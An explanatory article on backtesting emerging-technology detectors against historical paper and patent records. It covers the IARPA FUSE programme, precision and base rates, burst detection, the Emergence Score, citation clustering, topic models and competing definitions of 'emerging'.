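# Backtesting the detection of emerging technologies on historical publication records

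## What backtesting a technology-detection system involves

A technology-detection system, or detector, scans large collections of scientific papers and patents and flags topics that seem likely to become important soon. A backtest measures how well a detector works by giving it only the records that existed on some earlier date, then checking its flags against what happened in the following years. The term comes from finance, where traders test an investment rule on old prices before risking money on it.

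Most detectors follow the same basic routine. The software divides the literature into topics, for instance by grouping papers that cite one another or by picking out technical terms. For each topic and year, it then measures how many papers appeared, how recent their references are, and how many companies use the term in their patents. It combines these measurements into a score, ranks the topics by score, and flags those near the top. Each flag amounts to a forecast that the topic will meet a stated condition by a stated date.

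Governments, armed forces and companies have a use for such forecasts, as Klavans, Boyack and Murdick note in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (2020). *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government* (Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta, 2016) gives the most detailed account of what users want, based on interviews with staff at eleven US agencies. The office that decides on export controls looked up to five years ahead, at technologies close to sale. Research funders, such as the Air Force's basic research office and the institute for biomedical imaging at the National Institutes of Health, looked five to twenty years ahead. Most of these agencies forecast without automation, and many of the staff distrusted software that would automate the work. One pointed out that nobody can question a computer model or hold it to account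 for a wrong forecast.

In practice, a detector mostly supplies a reading list for human analysts. Probasco and Schoeberl (2024), in *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, used citation data to pick 17 clusters of artificial intelligence (AI) papers and gave the list to six experts on military uses of AI. The experts found one cluster, on detecting forged images, both unfamiliar and interesting. They also noticed that large language models were missing, but only because they already knew about them. They would have missed a similar gap in a field that none of them followed.

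Expert reaction is therefore a weak check on a detector. Comparing its forecasts with later outcomes is a better check, but a slow one. In 2020, Klavans and colleagues published forecasts for the growth of research topics from 2018 onwards, including generative adversarial networks and hate speech detection. They could not score the forecasts until they had data through 2021. A research funder with a horizon of ten or fifteen years would wait far longer, and the software may no longer be available by then. The clustering algorithm behind the older of the two models that Klavans and colleagues tested was already unavailable when their paper appeared. A backtest avoids the delay by using a forecast date far enough in the past that the outcome is already known.

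### The steps of a backtest

A backtest has six steps. The test that Klavans and colleagues ran for the year 2014 shows what each involves.

1. Fix the outcome. The tester writes down, before seeing any results, the later event that will make a flag right. In the 2014 test a topic had to increase its share of the world's publications by more than 8% a year, measured three years later.
2. List the candidate topics. The list has to contain everything the detector could have flagged, including topics that nobody now remembers. Klavans and colleagues sorted almost the whole of the Scopus database of publications into about 92,000 research communities, which are clusters of papers linked by citations.
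3. Restore the old record. The tester removes whatever entered the database later and rebuilds the topics from what remains. Klavans and colleagues came part of the way: they formed their communities from papers published up to 2012 and assigned newer papers to them afterwards, mainly by their references.
4. Set the forecast date. This is the date after which the detector may use nothing, so in practice the tester chooses it together with the state of the record to restore. The forecast year was 2014 and the outcome year 2017.
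5. Collect the flags. The detector scores every candidate and flags those at the top. The tester has to decide how many flags to allow, and Klavans and colleagues allowed one and a half times the number of communities that did in fact grow fast enough. That makes for a tidy comparison between fields, but a user in 2014 would have had to guess the number.
6. Score the flags. The tester compares every flag, and every candidate without a flag, with the outcome.

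### Precision, recall and base rate

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 topics, of which 100 later turn out to matter. It flags 150 topics, 50 of them correctly.

| | Later mattered | Did not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,800 | 9,850 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged topics that proved important (50 of 150, or 33%). Recall is the share of important topics that the detector flagged (50 of 100, or 50%). The base rate is the share of all candidate topics that proved important (100 of 10,000, or 1%).

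A precision of 33% is high relative to the base rate. Someone who picked 150 topics at random would expect one or two correct flags, so this detector does about 33 times better than chance. The percentage of correct verdicts is almost useless as a measure here. The detector classifies 9,850 of the 10,000 topics correctly, or 98.5%, while a system that never flagged anything would reach 99%.

Precision and recall trade off against each other. If the detector flagged 1,000 topics instead of 150, it would probably catch more of the important ones but also raise many more false alarms. Whether a missed topic or a false alarm is worse depends on the user. An analyst with time to look into twenty topics a month needs precision, while an agency that fears a surprise may accept a long list to get higher recall.

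The base rate depends heavily on which candidates are counted. In the 2014 test by Klavans and colleagues, 1,005 of the 26,709 communities with at least 20 papers that year met the growth condition, or just under 4%. The paper also gives a figure of about 1.5%, which appears to divide the number of fast-growing communities of that size by the number of communities of any size. Both figures are legitimate, but comparing the precision of two detectors requires knowing which kind of base rate was used for each. In computing, where the base rate was about 5%, the method had a precision of 43% and a recall of 65%. In the field that covers politics, law and economics, its precision was 20% and its recall was 30%.

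### The FUSE programme

The figures in the invented example, one flag in three correct and half of the important topics caught, match a target from Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE). This programme ran until 2017 and was sponsored by IARPA, the agency that funds high-risk research for the US intelligence services. ODNI's *IARPA Launches New Program to Enable the Rapid Discovery of Emerging Technical Capabilities* (2011) announced contracts for teams led by BAE Systems, Columbia University, Raytheon BBN Technologies and SRI International. FUSE aimed to give warnings two to five years ahead and was based on the hypothesis that a technology leaves detectable traces in papers and patents as it emerges.

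*Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition* (Murdick, 2010), the founding manager's presentation to prospective bidders, set out the original plan. It called for software that could process each month's new publications and assess every technical area in the world's literature within 24 hours of computing. Experts would then judge the top-ranked areas. The target was for them to rate more than 60% of these areas as high priority for review at the end of one stage, and more than 80% at the end of the next. The target was 70% for a last, harder stage on technologies that arise from several fields at once.

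Murdick called this measure precision, but it differs from precision in a backtest. An expert who calls a topic worth reviewing is giving an opinion about the present, and the topic may still never emerge. For recall, the plan was to check where the software ranked a control group of prepared cases, only some of which had emerged.

IARPA's FUSE program changed both what it ranked and how it evaluated the rankings. An early web page, *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program*, described plans to rank groups of related documents in English and at least two other languages. The later version, *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition*, refers instead to technical terms in English and Chinese. Terms are easier to score because anyone can count how often they appear in later documents, so the teams moved from comparing rankings with expert opinion to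 comparing them with later use of the terms.

In *Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents*, Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues tested BAE's ARBITER system by having it process patents up to a given year and forecast which terms would be used much more three years later. On Chinese patents, it reached a recall of 0.47 and a precision of 0.61. For English patents, the paper gives 0.49 and 0.52, apparently recall and precision in that order. Babko-Malaya and colleagues attribute the higher precision on Chinese patents to the base rate: a larger share of the Chinese terms went on to rise, so a flag was more likely to be right regardless of the system's skill.

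Babko-Malaya and colleagues also ran ARBITER as of 2007 on ten computing terms. "RFID antenna" received the highest forecast for 2010, and "quantum computing" received a zero, meaning stable or falling use. They were not surprised by the zero, since this run used only patents and few patents had mentioned quantum computing by then. The zero was a forecast of the term's use in patents over three years, not of the future of quantum computing. Every flag is similarly limited to the outcome the system was set up to predict.

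Murdick later co-authored the 2020 paper, which describes what went wrong with measurement. Over the years the FUSE teams tried a custom prominence score, the average percentage error of forecasts, several versions of precision, recall and the false alarm rate, and rank correlations, which compare the predicted order of topics with the order in which they actually grew. The main difficulty throughout was finding a performance measure that the programme could defend. Klavans and colleagues name three technical problems.

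Small counts made the growth rates unreliable. A community with five papers needs only seven papers three years later to pass the 8% condition, so two extra papers, perhaps from a single laboratory, can make an obscure topic count as a success. Thresholds were also a problem, because any line between emerging and not emerging is partly arbitrary. Two topics that grow by 7.9% and 8.1% a year fall on opposite sides of it, although no user would care about the difference. The last problem was leakage, where information from after the forecast date gets into the detector's training data and makes its forecasts look better than they could have been at the time.

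The FUSE programme also had to explain its scores to analysts and officials. After consulting likely users, it adopted a standard from weather forecasting. According to Klavans and colleagues, forecasters who warn of a major storm three days ahead are right about one time in three and miss about half of the storms that occur. Together, these rates give a critical success index of 25%, which FUSE used as its benchmark for predictions about research three years ahead. The comparison is easy to understand, but the skill of storm forecasters does not show how predictable research is or how many false alarms a research funder can tolerate.

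### Backtests and case studies

FUSE began with a simpler exercise than a backtest. Murdick said in FedInsider's *Intel Community Operative Builds Electronic Crystal Ball* that the early work would not try to predict anything. The researchers would take technologies known to have emerged, such as flash memory, and search the preceding decades of literature for early signs of them. Murdick's 2010 presentation does this for DNA microarrays, devices that measure the activity of many genes at once. It traces them from a patent application in 1989 through a paper in *Science* in 1991 to a commercial product in 1994, and shows the number of papers rising steeply afterwards.

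This is a case study, like most of the literature on emerging technologies. Klavans and colleagues found more than 25,000 documents in Scopus whose abstracts contain the phrase "emerging technology", and the vast majority call some technology emerging and then describe it. A good case study can suggest which signals to test, but it can't show how well they work, because it starts from a known success and contains no false alarms. Hindsight also makes the early signs look clearer than they were.

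A signal that precedes most successes can still be wrong most of the time, as figures from the 2020 paper show. One plausible signal is that a community's share of world publications is at its highest level so far. Among communities with at least 20 papers in 2013, 1,177 went on to meet the growth condition, and 967 of them (82%) had shown the signal. But 5,397 communities had shown it in 2013, and only 18% of those met the condition. A historian who studied only the successes would see the 82%, which is the signal's recall, but someone deciding in 2013 which topics to back needed to know its precision, which was 18%.

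Adding some failures to the collection helps, and the FUSE plan provided for this, but a hand-picked set still distorts the result. Suppose the detector from the 10,000-topic example is tested on 100 successes and 100 failures, and the failures are no more likely to be wrongly flagged than the average topic. It still flags 50 of the successes, and at its false alarm rate of 100 in 9,900, it wrongly flags about one of the failures. Its precision is now 98%, compared with 33% on the full list, although the detector has not changed.

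## How trend signals are computed from papers and patents

A trend signal is a number that a detector computes for each topic from the publication record, such as the yearly growth in papers that use a term. Methods differ in what they treat as a topic and in how they separate a lasting rise from a chance one. All of them have settings, and an analyst who already knows which topics emerged can adjust these until those topics rank highest.

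### Term counts and growth rates

The simplest signal is the number of papers that use a term each year. Counting them takes some preparation because authors write the same thing in many ways. In *Emergence Scoring to Identify Frontier R&D Topics and Key Players*, Porter, Garner and colleagues extracted 197,960 noun phrases from the titles and abstracts of 13,349 papers on big data. Dropping phrases that occurred only once left 31,348, and merging variants of the same phrase left 22,474.

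A growth rate compares the counts for two years:

growth = (later count − earlier count) ÷ earlier count

Because the literature keeps growing, it is usually better to divide each count by the total number of papers that year and track the term's share.

An invented collection of papers on water purification contains 400 from each of ten years. The table gives the number of papers that use each of two invented terms.

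| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moss filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Clay mesh | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 25 |

Between years 9 and 10, use of "moss filter" grew by 300% and use of "clay mesh" by 25%. A detector that flags every term whose use at least doubled in the past year would flag "moss filter" but not "clay mesh".

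The main settings are the number of years to compare and the minimum count to consider. If the analyst requires ten papers in the latest year, "moss filter" drops out. If the comparison runs over five years, "clay mesh" shows growth of 33% a year, while "moss filter" has no defined growth rate because its earlier count was zero. Analysts often avoid this problem by adding a small constant to every count, but they must also choose that constant.

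### Burst detection

The yearly count of a rare term fluctuates so much that a simple growth rule produces many short, spurious rises. Kleinberg (2002), in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*, dealt with this by assuming that each term has a normal rate of use and one or more higher rates, and by penalizing every move to a higher rate. A rise counts as a burst only if it is large or long enough to outweigh the penalty. Kleinberg first developed the method for e-mails, using the gaps between messages. Papers arrive in batches, so the version for papers uses the proportion of each batch that contains the term.

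With two rates, the calculation for one term runs as follows.

1. Compute the normal rate p₀, which is the number of papers with the term divided by the number of all papers, over the whole period.
2. Set the high rate p₁ at s times the normal rate. The multiplier s is a setting, often 2.
3. For each year, work out how much better the high rate fits the count than the normal rate does. If r of the year's d papers use the term, the gain is r × ln(s) − (d − r) × ln[(1 − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₁)]. This is the difference between the logarithms of two binomial probabilities.
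4. Charge a cost of γ × ln(n) for each move from the normal rate to the high rate, where n is the number of years and γ is a second setting, usually 1. Moving back down is free.
5. Find the sequence of rates with the highest total gain after these charges. Each unbroken run at the high rate is a burst, and the sum of its yearly gains is its weight.

"Moss filter" appears in 10 of the 4,000 papers, so its normal rate is 0.25% and its high rate, with s at 2, is 0.5%. Its gains of 0.39 in year 9 and 4.56 in year 10 add up to 4.95. This exceeds the switching penalty of ln(10), or 2.30, so the term is in a burst from year 9. "Clay mesh" has a normal rate of about 2.5%, and its gains in years 8 to 10 add up to 13.0, so it is also in a burst, with more than twice the weight.

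Changing s can change which bursts are detected. If s is 8, the high rate for "clay mesh" is almost 20%, but the term reached only 6% in year 10, so its burst disappears. "Moss filter" keeps its burst because its use in year 10 was exactly eight times its average. Low values of s suit long, mild rises, while high values suit short, steep ones. In two centuries of State of the Union addresses, Kleinberg found that values of 8 and 16 picked out episodes of five to ten years, while small values often gave bursts lasting several decades. Binder's *Package {bursts}*, which implements the method in R, sets s to 2 and γ to 1 by default.

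Kleinberg also applied the method to the titles of papers at two database conferences from 1975 to 2001. Of the 30 heaviest bursts, seven were still running at the end: "mining", "warehouse", "similarity", "approximate", "web", "indexing" and "xml". Only these could have served as flags in 2001, since the others had ended. A backtest also has to cut the series off at the forecast date before computing anything, because the normal rate is an average over the whole period. Later papers would change that rate and could create or remove a burst in earlier years.

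Burst detection picks up changes in wording as readily as changes in research. "Data" and "base" burst in the late 1970s largely because many authors wrote "database" as two words. "How" burst in the titles of two theory conferences from 1982 to 1988, when titles such as "How to generate and exchange secrets" were in fashion.

### The Emergence Score

To limit noise, Carley, Newman and colleagues (2018), in *An indicator of technical emergence*, score only terms that pass a series of tests. The tests cover four properties that the FUSE programme associated with emergence: novelty, persistence, community and growth. The tests use ten years of papers on one field, with the first three years as a base period and the other seven as an active period.

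- **Persistence:** the term appears in at least three different years and at least seven papers.
- **Novelty:** it appears in less than 15% of the papers from the base period.
- **Growth:** at least twice as many papers use it in the active period as in the base period.
- **Community:** more than one author uses it, and these authors did not all write the same papers together.

A term that passes gets a score made up of three trends:

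Emergence Score = 2 × active trend + recent trend + slope

Porter and colleagues describe trends that each compare a term's use in two parts of its active period. Use is measured as the number of papers with the term divided by the square root of the number of all papers. The active trend is the figure for the last three active years minus the figure for the first three. The recent trend is 10 times the difference between the figure for the last two years and the figure for the two years before them. The slope is 10 times the difference between the figures for the last year and the middle year of the active period, divided (as the formula is presumably meant to be read) by the three years between them. A term counts as emerging if its score is at least 1.77.

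"Clay mesh" passes the first three tests easily, and passes the fourth if separate groups wrote the papers. The square root of 400 is 20, so its trends are:

- active trend: (16 + 20 + 25) ÷ 60 − (4 + 6 + 9) ÷ 60 = 0.70
- recent trend: 10 × [(20 + 25) ÷ 40 − (12 + 16) ÷ 40] = 4.25
- slope: 10 × (25 ÷ 20 − 12 ÷ 20) ÷ 3 = 2.17

"Clay mesh" scores 2 × 0.70 + 4.25 + 2.17, or 7.82, well above the cut-off. "Moss filter" fails the persistence test because it appears in only two years. The Emergence Score therefore flags "clay mesh" and not "moss filter", while the growth rule does the opposite. If the analyst lowers the persistence requirement to two years, "moss filter" scores 4.17 and the detector flags both.

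The sudden rise of the term "moss filter" may be the start of something important or the output of one funded project, and we can't tell which from the counts alone. Carley and colleagues accept a delay, so their score is not suited to spotting an idea within months of its first appearance.

Dividing a term's count by the square root of the field's total makes the result rise as the field grows, even if the term's share stays the same. A term in 2% of papers gets a figure of 0.4 when the field has 400 papers a year and 0.8 when it has 1,600. Such a term can therefore earn a positive score in a fast-growing field. For the same reason, a cut-off of 1.77 is easier to reach in a large field than in a small one.

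#### How well the score has predicted later use

Carley and colleagues tested the score on dye-sensitised solar cells, which use a dye to absorb light. They computed it for three ten-year periods and followed the terms for three years after each. The 13 terms flagged for 1991–2000 then grew by 97% a year, compared with 21% for all terms. The advantage shrank in later periods. The 107 terms flagged for 2001–2010 grew by 34% a year, compared with 20% for all terms.

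The lists of flagged terms were unstable. Only 36% of the terms flagged for 2000–2009 were flagged again for 2001–2010, although the two periods share nine of their ten years. Carley and colleagues advise against relying on individual terms and put more weight on the organisations and authors that use many flagged terms.

Porter and colleagues counted the papers that used each term in the three years after the score was computed. In the big data collection, terms with a score above 2 appeared in 209 papers on average, while terms with a score below zero appeared in 16. But the high-scoring terms were already much more common, and the score looks less successful when each group is compared with its own previous three years.

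| Field | Score | Average papers per term, previous three years | Next three years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big data | Above 2 | 120.9 | 208.7 | +73% |
| | Below 0 | 10.7 | 16.0 | +50% |
| Solar cells | Above 2 | 48.2 | 149.7 | +211% |
| | Below 0 | 14.5 | 37.1 | +156% |
| Non-linear programming | Above 2 | 13.8 | 15.8 | +14% |
| | Below 0 | 3.48 | 4.65 | +34% |

In non-linear programming, a mature branch of applied mathematics, the low-scoring terms grew faster. The score is better at finding terms that will remain prominent than those that will grow most. Porter and colleagues also used these results to choose the cut-off, so the results are not an independent test of it. They wanted a value between 1.5 and 2 and took the square root of pi, about 1.77.

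*A 3-dimensional Analysis for Evaluating Technology Emergence Indicators* (Liu and Porter, 2020) revised several of the tests. The original growth test was too easy to pass in a fast-growing field. Papers on solar cells were 9.4 times as numerous in the active period as in the base period, so a term that only doubled was growing more slowly than the field. The revised test requires a term to grow at least 1.5 times as fast as its field. Liu and Porter also count organisations instead of authors, because different authors often share a name. They remove terms that are too common to be informative; under the old rules, the highest-scoring term in the solar cell collection was "dye sensitized solar cell".

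With these changes, 57% of the flagged terms in research on nanoparticle drug delivery gained share over the next three years, compared with 53% for solar cells and 39% for non-linear programming. Liu and Porter do not give the same figure for terms that were not flagged, so it is unclear how much better than chance these results are. They also concede that growth rates alone would probably pick out much the same topics.

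In their sensitivity tests, the required number of papers and the score cut-off strongly affected how many terms passed, so these settings deserve the most suspicion. Changing the required number of years made little difference. Changing the novelty and growth thresholds also had little effect, because many terms never appear in the base period. Each additional organisation required by the community test removed about 8% of the terms on average.

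### Citation clusters followed over time

Tracking terms works poorly when researchers have not yet agreed what to call their subject. Citation-based detectors avoid this problem because papers on the same subject tend to cite one another whatever words they use. These detectors usually work in four steps.

1. Link the papers. A direct link joins a paper to each paper it cites. A co-citation link joins two papers that later papers cite together, and a coupling link joins two papers with references in common.
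2. Group the papers with a clustering algorithm, which looks for sets with many links inside the set and few to the outside.
3. Follow each cluster from year to year.
4. Measure its growth, and often other features such as the age of the papers that it cites.

Porter and colleagues describe how Small, Boyack and Klavans combined direct citation and co-citation across the Scopus database to identify 71 emerging topics, including cloud computing. Klavans and colleagues use a related method, with research communities and a four-indicator growth score. For patents, Liu and Porter cite Breitzman and Thomas's Emerging Clusters Model, a method for finding clusters of patents likely to have an unusually large effect on later technology. One of its indicators measures the variety of earlier technologies that a patent cites.

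The third step is the hardest to get right. An analyst can form the clusters once and assign new papers to them by their references, as Klavans and colleagues did. That keeps the topics stable, but a new subject has to go into an old cluster. The analyst can instead form new clusters each year and match them to the previous year's by the papers they share. Suppose last year's cluster has 40 papers, this year's has 50, and 30 are in both. Together they contain 60 different papers, so the overlap is 50%. If the analyst requires 40% overlap for a match, this counts as one topic that grew by a quarter, but if the requirement is 60%, it counts as an old topic disappearing and a new one appearing.

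The other main settings are the type of link, the minimum cluster size and the resolution, which determines whether the algorithm produces a few broad clusters or many narrow ones. Narrow clusters show steeper growth because they start from smaller numbers. Coupling links can form a cluster as soon as new papers are published, whereas co-citation links form only after later papers cite the new ones. Patent citation practice varies between regions, so a method that works on one region's patents may not work on another's.

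### Topic models

A topic model groups papers by their words instead of their citations. The best-known topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), represents a topic as a list of words with a probability for each, and a paper as a mixture of topics. A paper might be 70% about memory chips and 30% about graphene. The analyst chooses the number of topics, and the algorithm looks for the word lists and mixtures that best fit the text.

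LDA does not use publication dates, so the analyst calculates the trend separately. For each year, the analyst adds up a topic's shares of all the papers published. The paper in the example adds 0.7 to the total for memory chips and 0.3 to the total for graphene. Dividing a topic's total by the number of papers gives its share of that year's literature, and a rising share is the signal.

BERTopic, a newer method, uses a language model to turn each document into a list of numbers, with similar lists for documents that have similar meanings. It then shortens these lists, finds dense groups of documents and describes each group by its most typical words. Co-word clustering is much older and simpler. It groups words that often appear in the same documents.

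The number of topics is the most important setting for LDA. A small new subject disappears into a large old one if there are too few topics. Too many topics split one subject into several that rise and fall mostly at random. The minimum group size has a similar effect in BERTopic. Which words are removed beforehand matters for all these methods, because a filter against rare words also removes the vocabulary of new subjects.

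Topic models can also easily introduce leakage. If an analyst fits one to papers from 2000 to 2020 and then measures how fast its topics were growing in 2008, the topics' word lists already reflect the vocabulary of 2020. A topic may then seem to have a clear, early start, although nobody could have defined it at the time.

### Weak-signal maps

A weak signal is an early, little-noticed research direction that may later become important. Analysts look for such directions with a weak-signal map, which plots each term's average yearly frequency on the horizontal axis and its average growth rate on the vertical axis, with a line at the median of each.

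| | Rare | Common |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast growth** | Weak signal | Strong signal |
| **Slow growth** | Latent or unimportant | Established |

The term "moss filter" appears in an average of one paper a year and grew by 300% after its first appearance. "Clay mesh" appears in about ten papers a year on average and grew by 32% a year. If the median term in the collection appears in three papers a year and grows by 10%, "moss filter" is a weak signal and "clay mesh" a strong one. The map's main attraction is that it can show both kinds of signal.

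Small counts make growth rates unreliable, so most of the noise also falls in the weak-signal corner of the map. Some analysts draw a second map based on the number of documents containing each term, rather than its total occurrences, and keep only terms that fall in the same corner of both maps. This removes terms repeated many times in a single document, but few of those that are merely rare.

The analyst chooses how to set the map's dividing lines, and their position depends on which terms are kept. Removing the rarest terms raises the median frequency, which moves other terms into the weak-signal corner. Many versions also give recent years more weight, for example by reducing a count by 5% for each year of its age. The map doesn't specify when or how a term in that corner will matter, so the tester has to add an outcome and a time horizon to backtest it.

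### Comparisons on the same papers

Ranaei, Suominen and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating technological emergence using text analytics*, applied four methods to 65,222 papers on light-emitting diodes (LEDs) and 10,968 on flash memory, published up to 2016. Two methods looked for the words with the largest year-on-year increase, one in raw counts and the other in TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight if it appears often in a document but in few documents overall. The third method was the Emergence Score, and the fourth was LDA topic modeling, with 8 topics for LEDs and 15 for flash memory.

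To judge the results, Ranaei and colleagues listed concepts they expected to find, based on their own reading of recent papers. For flash memory, the list included several possible replacements, such as resistive memory, which stores data by changing a material's electrical resistance.

| Method | Found for flash memory | Found for LEDs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | Only general words such as "memory" and "voltage" | Only general words | No useful detail |
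| TF-IDF | Specific materials, and two alternative memory types | Specific materials and components | Top words changed almost completely each year |
| Emergence Score | Phase-change and resistive memory | Data transmission by visible light, perovskites, graphene, organic LEDs | Mixed with familiar terms such as "solid-state drive" |
| LDA | Phase-change and resistive memory, graphene, sensor devices | Organic LEDs, graphene, data transmission by visible light, two semiconductor materials | Too broad to show small changes |

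Ranaei and colleagues do not name a best method, recommending TF-IDF for detail and LDA for a broad overview. They are right not to rank the methods, because their design could not support a ranking. They wrote the list of expected concepts after the fact and did not count false alarms, and two of them, Porter and Carley, had helped develop the Emergence Score. They also credited LDA generously. Only two of its eight LED topics gained share over time, but they counted graphene and visible-light communication as successes because these words appeared in other topics. The word-count methods were at a disadvantage because Ranaei and colleagues left out any word that did not appear in both of the years they compared, so a new word could not register in its first year.

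Li et al. (2025), in *Evaluation of unsupervised static topic models’ emergence detection ability*, compared how early three kinds of topic model (co-word clustering, LDA and BERTopic) detect new topics in 171,499 biomedical papers, 63,199 computational linguistics papers and 439,819 e-mails from the energy company Enron. Each model produced 100 topics per collection. Li et al. then matched similar topics across the models and compared their growth curves by eye.

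The conclusion that co-word clustering detects topics earliest rests on thin evidence. The main example is research on bias and fairness in language software. BERTopic showed faint traces of this topic before 2000 and steady growth only after 2010, co-word clustering showed a gradual rise from the early 2000s, and LDA showed a rise between 1995 and 2005. On these dates, LDA was at least as early as co-word clustering. However, the LDA topic may be about a different subject, since its most typical words include "production", "game" and "expectation" as well as "gender" and "mitigate".

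Li et al. also report a numerical test on the computational linguistics papers. They trained one model on all the years and others on periods of a few years each. A document counted as emerging if its main topics were growing. The test measured how closely the short-period models agreed with the full model about which documents were emerging, using F1, a score that is high only if precision and recall are both high. LDA averaged 80.1% and BERTopic 56.6%. The test excluded co-word clustering because that method does not assign documents to topics.

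These figures measure how stable a model is, not how well it predicts. Each model is compared with the same type of model given access to later papers, so a model that made the same mistake in every period would score well. The growth test is also lenient. Li et al. count a topic as growing if its number of documents rises at all, and the number of papers in the collection rose from 551 in 1980–1984 to 18,822 in 2015–2019. With growth this fast, most topics would pass, and two models that label nearly everything as emerging will agree most of the time. Agreement was lower in the 1980s, when there were few papers to train on, and again after 2015, when deep learning was changing the field.

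## Defining “emerging” and choosing the outcome to predict

A backtest needs an outcome that anyone can check, such as the number of papers on a technology tripling within three years. Researchers disagree about what "emerging" means, so the word alone does not supply such an outcome. Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, found 12 studies that define emerging technologies, and no property appears in all 12. They combined the most common properties into a definition with five attributes: radical novelty, relatively fast growth, coherence, prominent impact, and uncertainty and ambiguity.

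### The five attributes

A radically novel technology uses a different basic principle from earlier technologies that did the same job, as with electric cars and petrol cars. An old technology can also be radically novel in a new setting. Wireless communication began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves, and it was radically novel again when people began using it for lighthouses, broadcasting and computer networks.

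Relatively fast growth means growing faster than other technologies in the same field. It can show in papers, researchers, companies, funding or products. A coherent technology has an identity separate from the fields it came from and a lasting group of people who work on it. Prominent impact can be narrow, so a diagnostic test that transforms the treatment of one disease qualifies. Uncertainty means nobody can put reliable probabilities on the possible results, and ambiguity means people do not yet agree on what the technology is for.

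The table shows what evidence a tester could find for each attribute, drawing mainly on the methods that Rotolo and colleagues review.

| Attribute | Evidence at the forecast date | Evidence that comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Radical novelty | Reviews, editorials and news articles that explain what is new | New clusters in citation or word networks |
| Relatively fast growth | Funding, downloads, and growth so far if there are enough papers | Counts of papers, patents and products |
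| Coherence | Fewer competing names, a common acronym, conference sessions, new journals | Clusters that hold together from year to year |
| Prominent impact | Only people's expectations | Citations, new kinds of organisation taking part, sales, changes in practice |
| Uncertainty and ambiguity | Conflicting predictions in reviews and news articles | Hardly any tested measures |

Prominent impact is the natural choice of outcome because it is the only attribute that lies wholly in the future at the forecast date. It is also the most common attribute, appearing in nine of the 12 studies. Growth can serve as a signal before the forecast date and as an outcome after it.

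A tester cannot require high values of all five attributes at once, because Rotolo and colleagues expect novelty and uncertainty to fall as a technology develops, while growth, coherence and impact rise. They also consider it rather meaningless to set absolute levels, since each attribute depends on the field. Their definition therefore has no thresholds, and the tester has to add them.

### Rival definitions

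Other definitions would produce a different list of successes from the same candidates. Small, Boyack and Klavans (2014) emphasise novelty and growth, while a 2002 definition by Porter and others requires much greater economic influence within about 15 years. Research on merging black holes, which grew quickly after physicists announced the first detection of gravitational waves in 2016, would count as emerging under a rule based on novelty and growth but not under the economic one.

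Smartphones present the opposite problem. Rotolo and colleagues point out that smartphones mostly combined existing technologies. The economic rule would include them, but a rule based on the 2010 definition by Cozzens and others might not, because that definition describes emerging technologies as increasingly science-based.

Definitions of emerging research topics often replace economic impact with scientific impact. *Detecting Emerging Technologies in Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem Using an Indicator-based Model* (Ghaemmaghami, Schiffauerova and Ebadi, 2022) describes one such definition by Wang, who measured scientific impact by citations. The paper's own method adds collaboration and technological impact, with patents used to measure technological impact. An influential theory with no practical use could meet Wang's definition but score poorly on technological impact.

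Adding one condition to the outcome can change a detector's score even when its flags stay the same. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tested a detector on papers from five AI conferences. A topic counted as a success if its number of papers in any year from 2023 to 2025 was at least three times its 2022 figure. The detector could flag only topics that had first reached three papers a year within the previous three years. It caught 19 of the 30 successes, a recall of 63%. Two of the misses were too old to flag: generative models, which grew 4.8-fold, and interpretability (the study of how AI models produce their outputs), which grew 4.4-fold. If the outcome had also required novelty, these two would not count as successes, and recall would rise to at least 19 out of 28, or 68%.

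### Outcomes used in practice

The delays in this table are rough and vary widely between fields.

| Outcome | What it measures | Time to appear |
|---|---|---|
| More use of a term | Whether authors take up the wording | 2–3 years |
| Growth in publication share | Whether the topic takes up more of the literature | 3–4 years |
| High citation rank | Influence on other researchers | 3–5 years |
| Heading in an official vocabulary | Recognition by cataloguers | 1–7 years or more |
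| Prizes | Recognition of a discovery by experts | Often 10 years or more |
| Citation by patents or clinical trials | Use of research in inventions or medicine | Several years |
| Products and sales | Commercial use | 5–20 years |
| Expert lists | Opinion of specialists | At once for present promise, years for proven importance |

#### Growth in papers

Publication outcomes are popular because they are available quickly and cover every candidate. Using them requires choosing between a topic's number of papers and its share of the literature. Khanbayov and Kurban's threefold rule depends on the field's overall growth, although they present it as independent of that growth. The five conferences published 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025, so a topic that kept the same share would have grown 2.3-fold. To triple by 2025, a topic needed to raise its share by only about a third. Klavans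 and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring growth in share.

*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) added a minimum size. A biomedical topic succeeds if it has at least 100 papers in the third year after the forecast year, and at least three times as many as in the year before the forecast. It fails if the number of papers drops by 30% or more. Of all the topics tracked, 1.4% succeeded and 9.4% failed. Gracia, who has a financial interest in the company that sells the detector's lists, states that the rule does not measure scientific truth, clinical value or commercial success. The detector flagged COVID-19, for example, and the rule marked that flag as a failure because the number of papers fell as the pandemic passed.

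#### Recognition

MeSH is the official vocabulary for indexing biomedical papers, and a new MeSH heading shows that cataloguers regard a topic as established. Gracia used old papers to estimate when five topics began to rise, then compared those dates with the dates their MeSH headings were created. Long COVID received a heading after one year, but spatial transcriptomics, which maps gene activity across a tissue, took seven. A new heading can also be a new label for old work, as with one that had 1,411 papers attached on the day it appeared.

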